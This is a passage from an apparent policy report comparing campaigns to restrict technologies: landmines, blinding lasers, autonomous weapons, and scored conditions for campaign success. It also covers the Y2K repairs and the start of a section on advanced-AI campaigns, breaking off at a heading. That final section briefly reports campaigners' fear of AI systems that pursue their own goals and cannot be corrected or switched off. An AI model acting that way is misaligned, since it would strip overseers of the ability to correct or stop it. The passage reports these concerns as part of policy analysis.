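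The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses, worked on all three campaigns. Each campaign took its demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments add a protocol for each kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

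### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or pulls a wire, and it can stay live for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s a common estimate was that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, many of them in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *Mines terrestres* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) notes that Human Rights Watch was one of them.

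The campaign also disputed the military case for mines. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by a retired British brigadier, who reviewed about two dozen wars since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had decided the outcome. That April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. The serving military chiefs disagreed, mainly because American plans for defending South Korea relied on mines.

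Governments first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 failed to reach agreement, and in May 1996 the members settled for a protocol that still allowed mines in marked and guarded fields, or mines that destroyed themselves after a time. Countries could delay some of the requirements for nine years. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it, and stayed out, as did Russia, China, India and Pakistan. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines.

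Treaty members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost ended. The treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined, such as the United States. Monitors know of only one American use of antipersonnel mines in the treaty's first 25 years, in Afghanistan in 2002. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, although mine clearance and the end of several wars account for part of the fall.

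Casualties have since risen again. The campaign's annual report counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half the total. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly blames new use and production. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

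The treaty has also begun to lose members. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all on or near Russia's border, gave notice of withdrawal, citing regional security. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at about the same time, which left 162 members. A country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine could not leave for that reason, so it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, though ABC News points out that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

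### Blinding lasers

The eye makes a laser more dangerous by focusing it. If light enters through a pupil 7 millimetres wide and the lens focuses it to a spot 0.02 millimetres across, the spot is 350 times narrower than the pupil. The light then falls on an area 350² times smaller, so it is about 120,000 times as intense at the retina as at the pupil. A beam too weak to burn the skin can therefore blind a person from a great distance, and surgeons cannot repair the retina.

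By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were investigating how to use them to blind people. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The proposal made no progress because most governments had never heard of such weapons and thought they were science fiction.

The campaigners had no victims to show, so they had to make people imagine the injury. The ICRC asked specialists what sudden, permanent blindness does to a young adult, and stressed the psychological damage. Three supporters of a ban wrote in 1992 that many countries still executed criminals but none still put out their eyes. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*. The title compared a future weapon to one that people knew had blinded soldiers in the First World War and that governments had already banned.

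In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes. Officials who had expected the problem decades later, if at all, began to take it seriously. Human Rights Watch lobbied hard in the United States, which had its own programme. That year the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the American military would not use lasers to blind people on purpose, and the Defense Department cancelled the programme.

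In October 1995, the Vienna conference that failed to agree on mines adopted by consensus a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol does not cover rangefinders and other lasers that might blind someone by accident, or dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight.

Armies gave up little when the protocol banned blinding lasers. These weapons need a clear line of sight and work badly through smoke or fog, and a soldier in a position to use one could usually shoot instead. Governments had come to agree that they would be of limited use in battle, and the protocol let armies keep the other lasers they valued. No army has since made blinding a regular method of war, but armies that saw little use in the weapon might not have adopted it even without a ban, so the protocol's effect is hard to measure.

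### The campaign against autonomous weapons

In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published by World Politics Review, the political scientist Charli Carpenter recounts how other organisations ignored the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigners who had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. They launched it outside Parliament in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

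CCW members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. Part of the difficulty is deciding which weapons the talks should cover. A pilot might pick out a tank on a screen and, when jamming cuts the radio link, software might steer the drone over the last few hundred metres. In that case, a person has still chosen the target. But if an officer sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a ten-kilometre square, nobody has chosen the particular target, and the officer may not know what the drone will hit or when. The two drones may differ only in their software.

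In 2023 the members gave the experts their first three-year mandate and asked them to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Votes in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, show that governments widely share the concern. The assembly passed a nonbinding resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3.

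By March 2026 the experts' draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at the time that Guterres's deadline would realistically be missed. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed the matter to the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November.

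Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots has counted 98 states that support a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was enough and objected to the procedure, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Israel was also opposed, and that Russia's objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

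The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Members told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and the physicist and AI campaigner Max Tegmark complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments had merely agreed to go on talking for a fourteenth year. The new mandate is a little stronger than the old one because the experts now have an instrument to draft, but a promise to draft one is not yet effective action.

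Some observers and former officers told Farge that governments should consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did over mines. A majority could then write a binding treaty without Russian or American consent. But several of the main producers would stay outside the treaty, and it probably would not restrain them. The mine ban does seem to have restrained the United States, which also stayed outside, but retired American generals had said that the country could manage without mines.

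### Autonomous weapons in war

It is hard to establish how far armies already use these weapons. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones in Libya might have hunted retreating soldiers the year before without a link to an operator, but it did not confirm that they had killed anyone. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". At a press conference some weeks before the Geneva meeting, neither the ICRC nor the UN could confirm that anyone had ever used them, according to Swissinfo. Ukrainian drones have reportedly carried AI, and American software has reportedly picked out targets in the Middle East, but a person may have approved each attack. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been deployed in a few conflict zones, though not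 yet widely, but this does not establish whether any of them has attacked without a human decision.

Some of this confusion comes from how autonomous weapons are defined. A broad definition includes guns that ships have long carried, which fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could decide to. The rest comes from a lack of clear evidence. A surgeon can recognise a mine injury, but a crater doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Autonomous weapons may therefore already have victims whom the campaign can't identify.

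### Carpenter's gatekeepers

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, asks why some weapons attract campaigns while others that seem just as objectionable do not. Carpenter focuses on the best-connected organisations in a network of campaigners, whereas the usual explanations focus on governments or the activists who first raise an issue. Other groups follow if Human Rights Watch or the ICRC takes up a cause, but a cause they pass over makes no progress, however many activists care about it. These leading organisations took up landmines and blinding lasers. They did not take up depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells that some people blame for illness in war zones, and as of 2011 they had not taken up autonomous weapons either.

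Events the following year were an unusually good test of this argument. Activists had been arguing against autonomous weapons for eight years, but there was no campaign. Then Human Rights Watch, a central organisation, acted, and others joined within weeks. Drones had become much more prominent during those eight years, which may help explain when Human Rights Watch acted, but hardly explains why nine organisations acted within a month of one another.

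The argument explains which causes get a campaign much better than it explains which campaigns succeed. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch backed all three campaigns, but only two ended in a ban. Governments also helped choose the causes, since Sweden and Switzerland had raised blinding lasers years before Human Rights Watch took an interest. Central organisations want to spend their money on causes they can win, so if the causes they adopt do better, the reason may be that these organisations are good at judging what governments will concede.

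### Military value and moral shock

Other scholars start from the governments' side. Morton Royse wrote in 1928 that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely the rules of war are to restrict it. Governments weigh that effectiveness against public outrage at what the weapon does to people. On this view, a weapon is difficult to regulate before it is used because it hasn't injured anyone yet. Campaigners who have no victims to point to therefore appeal to outrage about something already banned, as the ICRC did with gas. The political scientist Richard Price, who studied the landmine campaign, calls this grafting.

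The three cases fit fairly well. Mines caused great shock and many officers doubted their value, so most governments banned them, though several that still relied on them refused. Blinding lasers offered armies little, so shock borrowed by analogy was enough to get them banned. Autonomous weapons look very useful, because jamming doesn't stop a drone that can finish its attack alone, and one operator can send out many at once. The campaign against them has also tried grafting, and in 2013 many people hailed it as the next landmine campaign, but opponents replied that it was exaggerating with visions out of science fiction. The laser campaign had met much the same reply and still won, so the analogy can't explain why the outcomes differed, and military value is the better candidate.

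The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are stronger evidence than any comparison between weapons. The governments that left knew that mines injured people in 2025 just as they had in 1997, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they had come to think they were more likely to need mines.

Military value is hard to judge, however. The United States was paying to develop blinding lasers until 1995, which is evidence against the later claim that armies gave them up because they were useless. The officers' letter and the ICRC study on mines were at least written before the decision, though their authors wanted a ban or worked for people who did. High military value can also give governments a reason to support a ban. In 1907 Britain supported a renewed prohibition on bombing from the air because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. Some governments that want binding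 rules on autonomous weapons may also hope to restrain richer armies.

Timing matters too. The political scientist Neil Renic, in a talk announced by Oxford University, distinguishes between rules made before a weapon is used, rules made while it is new and not yet widespread, and rules made after long use. The laser ban was well timed. Products were already on sale, so nobody could dismiss the weapons as fantasy, but no army depended on them yet. Autonomous weapons seem to be passing from Renic's first stage into the second. This should make the danger easier to demonstrate, but it also lets armies learn what the weapons can do for them.

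### Failed rules as templates

Some scholars of regulation before use also argue that an early rule can be worth having even if it fails, because later negotiators build on it. Their best example, a small one, began in 1868, when 19 governments renounced bullets that explode in the body. Britain later made a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded instead of exploding, and argued that the old declaration did not cover it. At The Hague in 1899, other delegates replied that their proposed ban on expanding bullets was much like the language Britain had accepted in 1868. Britain accepted the ban in 1907. Its rivals also had a selfish motive, since they expected the ban to hurt mainly the British, but they did use the earlier rule, and the later one has held up well.

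Aerial bombing is the harder case. The attempts to limit it went as follows:

| Year | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons | Britain refused to ratify it; it expired |
| 1907 | Renewal of that ban, and a ban on attacking undefended towns by any means | Too few powers ratified the renewal; all the main belligerents bombed cities in the First World War |
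| 1923 | The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which forbade bombing to terrorise civilians | No government adopted them |
| 1932–1934 | An American plan to abolish bombing aircraft | Rejected, partly because airliners could be converted |
| 1977 | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which limits attacks from the air on targets on land | In force, though not all the major powers have joined |

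Those who see templates here point out that the early rules continued to have some influence. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. Governments promised at the start of the Second World War not to attack civilians from the air. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the rules as binding custom, although states had never adopted them, when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

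This is good evidence that lawyers remember old texts, but only weak evidence that those texts protected anyone. The promises of 1939 lasted only months, and bombing then killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and Japan. That experience would have given governments enough reason to write the 1977 rules even without the 1899 text. The claim that failed rules serve as templates is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a failed rule may be used later. A fairer test would compare weapons that had an early, failed rule with similar weapons that had none, or check the drafting records for evidence that the earlier text helped negotiators in 1977 reach an agreement they could not have reached without it.

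Landmines give the idea some support, though their rules were made after the weapon was in wide use. The weak protocol of 1980 was followed by a ban in 1997. According to MAG, the ban then inspired the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, though in that case negotiators were copying a success. If the talks on autonomous weapons fail in 2028, a later treaty may well use their wording on human control, but with bombing, 78 years passed between the first rule and the one that governments finally adopted.

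## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain twelve campaigns that differ enough to score separately. The campaign against lead, for example, stalled in 1925 and succeeded in the 1970s. Each score below describes conditions at the date shown, when the main decision was made or due, because later conditions cannot explain that decision.

| Campaign | Concreteness | Focusing event | Expert agreement | Substitute | Industry alignment | Few producers | Verifiability | Low cost of acting first | Outcome |
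|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Effective |
| Lead, 1925 | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Stalled |
| Lead, 1973 | Partial | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Effective |
| Climate, 1997 | Partial | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Stalled |
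| Test ban, 1963 | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Effective |
| Nuclear freeze, 1983 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial | Absent | Stalled |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Effective |
| Mirror life, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Too early |
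| GM crops in Europe, 1999 | Absent | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Effective |
| Landmines, 1997 | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Effective |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Partial | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Effective |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stalled |

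### The doubtful scores

The harm was only partly concrete where scientists could measure something but nobody could name the victims, as with CFCs, climate change and lead in 1973. The people killed by lead in 1924 could be named, but they were factory workers rather than the drivers and children the critics wanted to protect. Everyone knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but nobody could show that one more missile would lead to a war. Blinding lasers had no victims, but the beam would injure the eye directly.

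Mad cow disease counts as only a partial focusing event for GM crops because it had nothing to do with them. Two advertisements also count as a partial focusing event for the laser campaign. Storms and heatwaves draw attention to climate change, but AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) finds mixed evidence that they make people more concerned, and less evidence that they affect policy.

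Expert agreement on CFCs was only partial in 1987, because researchers had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. In 1963 scientists agreed that children were absorbing fallout but not on how much it harmed them. The biologists of 1974 mostly agreed, but they had a stake in the outcome. The landmine score covers only agreement about the injuries, since officers still disagreed about whether armies needed the weapon.

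The scoring is most lenient in the substitute column, where underground tests count as a substitute for tests in the air, weakened bacteria for ordinary ones, and a rifle for a blinding laser. Refiners in 1925 had better alternatives to lead than refrigerator makers had to their chemicals in 1987, although a sceptic could lower the score for lead to partial because alcohol was hard to supply in bulk. In the climate change case, substitutes are scored as absent for 1997 but would be scored as partial today.

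In the weapons cases, armies and their laboratories count as the producers. Industry alignment is partial where one powerful group accepted the restriction and another resisted it. Restrictions were accepted by General Motors but not Ethyl, by supermarkets but not Monsanto, and by DuPont but not the European CFC makers. The American military chiefs accepted the test ban on a condition, and officers were split over mines. The score for lasers could be higher, but the United States was still funding laser weapons of the banned kind in the year of the ban.

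Climate change fails on the number of producers because, as Harrison notes, the largest private oil companies account for only about 15 per cent of production. Several cases score partial on verifiability because outsiders could check only some of the activity, such as missile silos but not warhead factories, or laboratories with federal grants but not private ones. Canada gave up little by acting first on mines, while Finland would have given up much more. Either nuclear power could have moved its tests underground alone, but neither wanted to limit itself unless the other did too.

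### What separates the successes from the failures

A campaign's total score predicts its outcome poorly. If each condition earns two points when present and one when partial, the lead campaign scores 11 out of 16 both in 1925, when it stalled, and in 1973, when it succeeded. The landmine campaign scores only 8, although it also succeeded.

No condition is fully present in all seven effective campaigns, but four are at least partly present in each: a substitute, industry alignment, verifiability, and little disadvantage to a country that acts first. Each of the other four is missing from at least one campaign. Landmines had many producers, recombinant DNA had caused no concrete harm, and the campaign against GM crops won even though most of the scientific evidence was against it.

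Concreteness, focusing events and expert agreement mainly help a campaign get attention, and one can substitute for another. Worry among a few respected biologists drew attention to recombinant DNA, as sick fishermen did to nuclear testing before the test ban. But stalled campaigns had these advantages too. Climate campaigners had the strongest expert agreement, and critics of leaded petrol had front-page coverage of deaths. These conditions seem to get a campaign onto the lower rungs of the ladder, but whether behaviour changes depends more on what the restriction costs and who bears the cost.

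Weak verification can also matter less when a country loses little by acting first. A country that gains from its own ban, as the United States did with CFCs, does not need to know whether other countries are cheating. The test ban lacked this advantage, so the two governments had to find a version that each could check from its own territory.

Industry alignment is the only condition at least partly present in every effective campaign and absent from every stalled one. If scores were assigned at random, a condition absent from four of the eleven decided campaigns would match the four stalled ones once in 330 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who scores the campaigns already knows how each one ended, and "partial" leaves a lot of room for judgment. The result also depends on one campaign, lead in 1925. The other three stalled campaigns, on climate change, the freeze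 and autonomous weapons, lacked a substitute and a low national cost as well as industry alignment, so they can't show which of the three conditions mattered.

The 1925 campaign against leaded gasoline also lacked something that is not among the eight conditions, a body with the power to decide. The Surgeon General could not ban leaded gasoline in 1925, whereas the EPA could in 1973. This ninth condition would fit several other cases. Canada moved the landmine talks out of a forum where one country could block them, five governments had enough votes to stop approvals of GM crops, and American supporters of the nuclear freeze had no way to bind the Soviet Union. But the idea comes from the cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

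### Whether a substitute must exist first

CFCs are the counterexample. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) finds that the Montreal Protocol increased both scientific research and invention on alternatives to ozone-depleting substances, contrary to the common story that the alternatives were ready beforehand. The London School of Economics' summary of the paper attributes almost all of this work to the treaty. That is probably too strong, since DuPont had identified several candidates by 1980, but the work that made them usable came later.

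Game theorists had predicted that countries would agree on such limits only when compliance was cheap. Dugoua reconciles this prediction with the ozone case by assuming that an agreement can change the cost of compliance. If a first, limited agreement leads companies to develop a cheap substitute, the dilemma in the earlier payoff table can disappear before countries negotiate the next round.

A rule can be made before a substitute exists, but there must be a believable prospect of one. Negotiators in 1987 had reason to think that chemists would develop CFC substitutes within about five years. Supporters of the nuclear freeze could offer no other way to deter the Soviet Union. In 1925, by contrast, refiners had workable alternatives to lead but kept selling leaded gasoline because nobody made them stop.

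### Whether industry must be won over

Harrison concludes that activists can overwhelm corporate interests, and notes that biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003. But most GM crops did well in the United States, so that spending does little to explain why they failed in Europe. Ethyl and Monsanto are better evidence for the conclusion, because Ethyl fought the EPA in court and Monsanto never came to agree with its critics, yet both lost. In each case a powerful company elsewhere in the supply chain had changed sides. A campaign may therefore not need the producer's support if it can win over the producer's customers, or the firms whose products work alongside the producer's.

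Germany's exit from nuclear power is a harder case for even this weaker claim. A 2010 law extended the lives of the country's reactors, which Harrison says was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners. Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed course after the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year, while under electoral threat from the Greens. One owner, Vattenfall, sought €4.7 billion in compensation. The last reactors closed in April 2023, even though energy had become much more expensive since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A party able to take votes from the government can, it seems, sometimes take the place of an industrial ally.

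Even where industry came to support action, it often did so after a rule had been passed or threatened. General Motors needed unleaded petrol because the Clean Air Act had ordered cuts in other pollutants. DuPont backed an international limit on CFCs once its managers expected a harsher American law. In such cases, legislators had already changed what was profitable, so the advice to win over industry first gets the order wrong.

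### Whether a disaster must come first

The campaigns on lead in 1973, recombinant DNA and landmines all succeeded without a single dramatic event. The size of a disaster doesn't predict the response either. AI Impacts lists events that campaigners have used as warnings about a technology, and rates each event's harm and relevance. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, yet it reinforced a tightening of American rules that had already begun, and for decades no company started building a new plant in the country. Covid-19 killed millions, and some people suspect that it came from a laboratory, but in 2023 AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on virus research. An American presidential order halting federal funding for dangerous research of this kind came only in May 2025.

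A disaster seems most likely to produce a rule against the same kind of disaster. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required double hulls on tankers. Concern about climate change rose soon afterwards, but AI Impacts judges that this was mostly unrelated to the spill. The deaths of 1924 led to safer lead factories, and the *Lucky Dragon* gave officials a reason to enlarge the danger zone. In both cases, campaigners still had to connect the accident to the wider harm.

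The list consists mainly of events that people remember because a policy followed, so it cannot show how often a disaster leads to no policy.

### Three earlier comparisons

Harrison estimated how far protest changed the outcome in several campaigns, by the same measure as for GM crops.

| Decision | Influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
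| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard-led experiment on dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards the freeze campaign's position | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment on dimming sunlight | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| American–Soviet arms treaties after the freeze | 5–15 |
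| Kazakhstan's surrender of its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

"Protest" here includes open letters and other public advocacy. Harrison spent two to five hours on most of these cases, far less than on GM crops, and says important factors may be missing. The ranges are therefore informed guesses. Some are also contested. Peterson's study of White House papers, for example, gives the freeze much less influence than 20 to 40 points.

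The higher estimates are mostly for decisions that required little of the people who made them, such as setting a target or cancelling a university's balloon flight. The lower ones are mostly for treaties and arsenals. This pattern agrees with the table of conditions, but all the estimates are one person's judgement. Harrison also looked for technologies that people had restrained and where protest might have helped, so the cases were selected partly by outcome, the same fault Geddes found in studies of fast-growing economies. The sample supports the claim that protest can matter but can't show how often it fails.

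Loke asked when scientists or companies restrain themselves. Starting from 20 leads, Loke spent one to two hours on each and rated it high, moderate or low on three questions: whether private actors led the effort, whether it involved technology, and whether the danger fell on outsiders. Six cases survived. Five factors seemed to make self-restraint more likely:

- the risk is prominent
- the government looks ready to step in
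- the field is small
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers help
- well-known scientists lend their names.

The two most successful efforts were the Asilomar meeting and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign of 1939–1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to hold back a result on carbon, and journals later joined a scheme to screen sensitive papers. The physicists faced no threat of regulation, so even that factor is not essential to success.

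Gatekeepers of the kind Loke describes and the threat of regulation both seem to matter beyond self-governance. Supermarkets played a similar gatekeeping role in the GM dispute, and the threat of regulation moved DuPont. But Loke warns that six cases, many of them from biology, cannot show how much each factor counts. Loke also asked what starts self-governance efforts rather than whether they reduce harm.

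Maas's list of delayed and abandoned technologies is the broadest of the three and gives the least information about causes. It ranges from Japan's 250-year restriction of firearms to nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

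Maas lists many clear examples of people turning down a promising technology, and one is enough to refute the claim that this never happens. The list can't show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead. Many of the examples also involved no campaign, and their causes are open to dispute. For instance, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

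### The Year 2000 fault

The pattern was formed without the Year 2000 computer fault, so that case can be used to test it. In the 1960s programmers saved costly memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1950 would subtract 50 from 99 in 1999 and get 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) traces the first published warning to the computer scientist Robert Bemer in 1971. The comparison is loose because the campaigners who followed wanted to repair a technology rather than limit it.

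By the mid-1990s, the Y2K campaign had all four conditions shared by the effective campaigns. Programmers knew they could fix the problem by writing years with all four digits, or by telling the program to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. A firm could check its systems by setting the clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would let nobody in or out, according to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). A firm that made the repair protected itself whatever its competitors did, so industry had its own reason to act, and no country lost by going first. Although no disaster had happened, everyone knew the date by which the repairs had to be finished. Australia's Treasury observed that this precise timing let firms plan ahead, according to *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* in The Canberra Times.

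The pattern correctly predicts effective action on the Y2K bug. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that their accounts might not pass unless someone certified their essential systems. Congress encouraged firms to share what they found by limiting their liability for honest disclosures. But this is a fairly easy test of the pattern, because there was no collective action problem to overcome. The pattern also fails to explain why most organisations did little until a few years before the deadline, even though memory had become cheap and programmers had always known how to make the repair.

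At the first congressional hearing, in April 1996, the estimated cost was $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion and the United States as a whole about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The committee's worldwide estimate of $500 billion came from a *Newsweek* journalist. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion and calls the evidence poor.

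Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued since about whether the money spent on Y2K repairs was necessary. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of it was wasted. Italy made far less effort than the English-speaking countries, many small firms did nothing, and neither had serious trouble. Quiggin thinks that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that the chairman of a House subcommittee had already argued that company boards would never have allowed such waste. Quiggin's account of incentives is a good answer to this. A manager who argued for doing less would get little credit if all went smoothly and much of the blame if it did not. Fear of lawsuits added to the pressure in the United States.

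Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's work on the fault and so had a stake in its reputation, answers that engineers corrected thousands of errors in time. When a Swedish nuclear operator set its computers forward in 1998, the reactor shut down. One error that remained gave more than 150 pregnant women in Britain wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Thomas argues that late starters escaped because suppliers had already corrected shared products and new tools had cut the cost of repair from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. Italy had also spent money on the problem. Thomas quotes figures of $97 per telephone line there in 1999, about half the American level of $195.

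The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. The waste was probably greatest in checking embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. Experts had forecast that 2 to 3 per cent would fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. The Senate committee reported this but still judged the whole effort justified, because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real and that doing less was too risky.

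After Y2K, neither the American nor the Australian government compared the costs with the benefits. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind. In KSJD's radio interview *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), Loeb said that people who do what a crisis requires often find the crisis remembered as a joke.

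## What campaigns about advanced AI have asked for and obtained

The public campaign over advanced AI began with open letters in 2023 and has since led to state laws, rival election funds and a lawsuit. Its main demand has grown from a six-month pause to a ban.

Campaigners fear that companies will build AI systems that pursue goals of their own and that nobody can correct or switch off. They also fear misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a germ or break into a power grid. They think competition makes both dangers worse, because a company that stops to check its system expects a rival to overtake it. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the organisations suing the leading developers warn of a permanent loss of control. Some developers partly agree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, in 2025 put the chance of AI's future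 going "really, really badly" at one in four.

### From a pause to a ban

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter drew a great deal of attention, but no laboratory announced a pause. Musk set up a new AI company that month, and within a year Google and Anthropic had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

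In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy because it included no demand that they change anything.

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside testers. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Britain held an international summit in November and founded an institute that still tests new models. The extinction statement probably contributed to these steps but did not start them, since the White House had called in the companies' chief executives weeks before the statement appeared. Biden's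 order had not stopped or delayed any model when President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The statement's signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once President Obama's national security adviser.

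Within a year, both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, which would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Neither country has passed a ban. By November 2026, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to *Reason* magazine.

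### California and New York

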